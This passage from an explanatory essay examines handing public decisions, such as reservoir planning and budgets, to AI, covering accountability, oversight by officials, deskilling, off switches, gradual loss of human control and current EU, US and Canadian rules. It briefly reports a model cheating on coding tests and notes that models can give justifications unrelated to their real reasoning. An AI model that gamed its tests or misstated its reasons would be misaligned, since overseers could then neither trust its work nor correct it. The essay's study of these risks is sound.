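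If a formula determined when to build, construction firms would probably shift their lobbying to the people who choose its weights and supply its data. This could be an improvement if those people worked in public, but few voters follow arguments about model inputs.

### Can people object?

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a very capable AI shouldn't replace voting by working out what citizens want, because voters know how an election counts their preferences and have equal control over the result, but could not follow how an AI system turned their words into numbers. The objection would remain even if the system usually reached the decision that voters would have made.

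Experts can be hard to question too. In a chapter that *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises, Bertsou and colleagues compare rule by experts with decisions by AI. Both promise efficient, evidence-based decisions, but AI can make those decisions harder to understand and challenge. By contrast, a farmer can have an engineer called to a public inquiry and ask her why she chose 2030.

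*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part test of accountability: information, debate and judgment. In the reservoir case, the farmer would need to find out how the company reached its date, challenge that date before an independent body, and see that body impose consequences if the company was wrong. A published score with no hearing would provide only some of the information.

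Caputo thinks administrative law, which governs public agencies, offers a partial solution. Judges often know less about water or medicines than the agency they review, but they can still check whether it kept within a limited mandate, considered the evidence, answered public comments and gave its true reasons. He suggests similar requirements for AI systems and would reserve some decisions for people. He describes his proposals, which concern using AI to govern AI, as preliminary, but the requirements would suit a water plan equally well.

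Two of these requirements are harder to enforce on a machine. A language model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting models will eventually reveal more about a model's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's, but a court can't rely on that yet. Also, a limited mandate works only if the system keeps to it, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its coding tests.

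### Officials who approve without checking

Many safeguards rely on a person to review the machine's proposal. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning by Wagner and others that officials may "rubber stamp" such proposals because they lack the time, context or skills to judge them. Officials may also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility, since they risk more blame for a mistake if they overrode the system.

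The evidence on how people respond to automated advice is mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites a 1999 study by Skitka and others, in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid. But Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. In the American child-protection trial, workers combined a score with their own knowledge, and children had fewer injuries. Human review can work, but an agency has to test whether its own review does.

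With the invented numbers from the off-switch game, an official who approves everything gets an average of −2 per proposal, the same as with no review. If she approves every good proposal, she must also reject more than a quarter of the bad ones for the system to be worth using. An agency could measure this by adding 40 proposals with known faults to her year's work without telling her. If she rejects 20 of them, the average value of a proposal is +2. If she rejects only 8, it is −0.4, and the agency should give her more time or stop using the system.

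A planner who delegates judgements to a machine may lose the ability to make them herself. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of them before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so another change may explain the drop. Planners who assess one reservoir in a career get far less practice than these doctors.

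An off switch is also harder to use safely when people have lost the skill to do the work themselves. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) warns that financial authorities could become so dependent on AI that they could not exercise control without it, and turning it off might seem too dangerous. In the off-switch game, stopping has a payoff of 0. If the payoff were −5 because nobody could run the water network by hand, a doubtful action worth −2 would be better than stopping. An agency that wants a usable switch therefore has to keep paying people to practise the work, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

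### Values that outlast the people who chose them

A system can keep applying a value after the people who chose it have changed their minds. In June 2026, for example, reviewers recommended lower discount rates than those in the British Treasury's February guidance. A planning system with the February rates built in would have kept rejecting schemes that pass at the lower rates, and its users might not have known why.

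Laws preserve old values too, sometimes for a century, but officials and judges reinterpret old laws as circumstances change, and people can read the text. A weight inside a model is easier to forget. A new system trained on the old one's decisions could reproduce the weight even after someone had deleted it.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that people often discover what they value by living with a choice, so an adviser that treats their present goals as settled can mislead them. Ji also warns that a score or probability can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty. The paper is mainly about personal choices such as a career, but both points apply to decisions about a valley. Residents who now see it as farmland may come to value it as one of the last places without houses, and a precise forecast of its worth in 2080 would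 hide that possibility.

Keeping values open to revision conflicts with the argument for independent central banks, that a government sometimes does better by limiting its own later choices. Blinder answered that "Delegated authority must be retrievable", even if Congress hardly ever retrieves it. For an automated system, a legislature could make the weights expire every five years unless it votes to renew them. This would interrupt long-term policy more often, but it would prevent old weights from staying in force merely because nobody remembered them.

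### A gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many sensible delegations could add up to a permanent loss of control. Governments serve their citizens partly because voters can dismiss them, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which people can refuse to do. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their taxpayers.

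Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until they held power only in name, even if elections continued. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a state or company that kept people in charge could fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

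Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He argues that the scenario is less plausible because it discounts the possibility of major social conflict as AI spreads. His historical comparisons show that societies have redirected technologies before, though he doesn't claim that they will redirect AI.

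Experience so far partly supports both sides. Courts, journalists and angry citizens stopped automated welfare schemes in Australia and Arkansas. But Robodebt, the Australian scheme, lasted about four years, and both schemes did narrow jobs that staff could take back. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but nobody can yet say how likely its extreme outcome is.

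A government can watch for the early stages without settling that question. Each year it could record which tasks its staff can still do without the system, how often they overrule it, and whether any outsider has successfully challenged a result. A reservoir planner who checks only her own project would miss the trend, because each delegation can pass all four tests while the total amount delegated keeps growing.

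### What do current rules cover?

The EU, the United States and Canada all have rules for automated public decisions, and all of them rely partly on human oversight.

| Rule | What it covers | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Decisions about a person that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects | With some exceptions, a ban; where the law allows such decisions, safeguards such as human review |
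| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Listed uses, including eligibility for public benefits | Risk management, records and oversight by competent people |
| US budget office memorandum, April 2025 | Federal agencies' AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeals, though agencies can grant waivers |
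| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decisions that a system makes or helps to make | Impact assessment; a person makes the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels |

Much of the European protection is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, but it covers only fully automated decisions, so an agency could apparently avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's highest court narrowed that gap in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

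Canada's directive most closely matches the tests for the reservoir, because its impact levels depend partly on how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The American memorandum is easier for a later administration to withdraw than a statute, and it binds agencies but not Congress.

None of these rules was written for setting a budget. Article 22 and the Canadian directive protect people or businesses that are the subject of a particular decision, while a budget affects everyone but rarely singles anyone out. The EU's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, so it could cover software that controls a reservoir's gates but not software that recommends when to build the reservoir. The American memorandum might apply if an agency relied on AI to cut a service that people's safety depended on, though its safeguards suit individual cases better than decisions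 about how to divide a budget.

Legislatures in all three places still have to approve public spending, which is the main legal protection against an automated budget. This protection is weak if members see only the finished figures. American agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses, but an entry for a budgeting tool would not show which amounts it had proposed or what weights it had used. A legislature could require agencies to disclose both before it approves the money.
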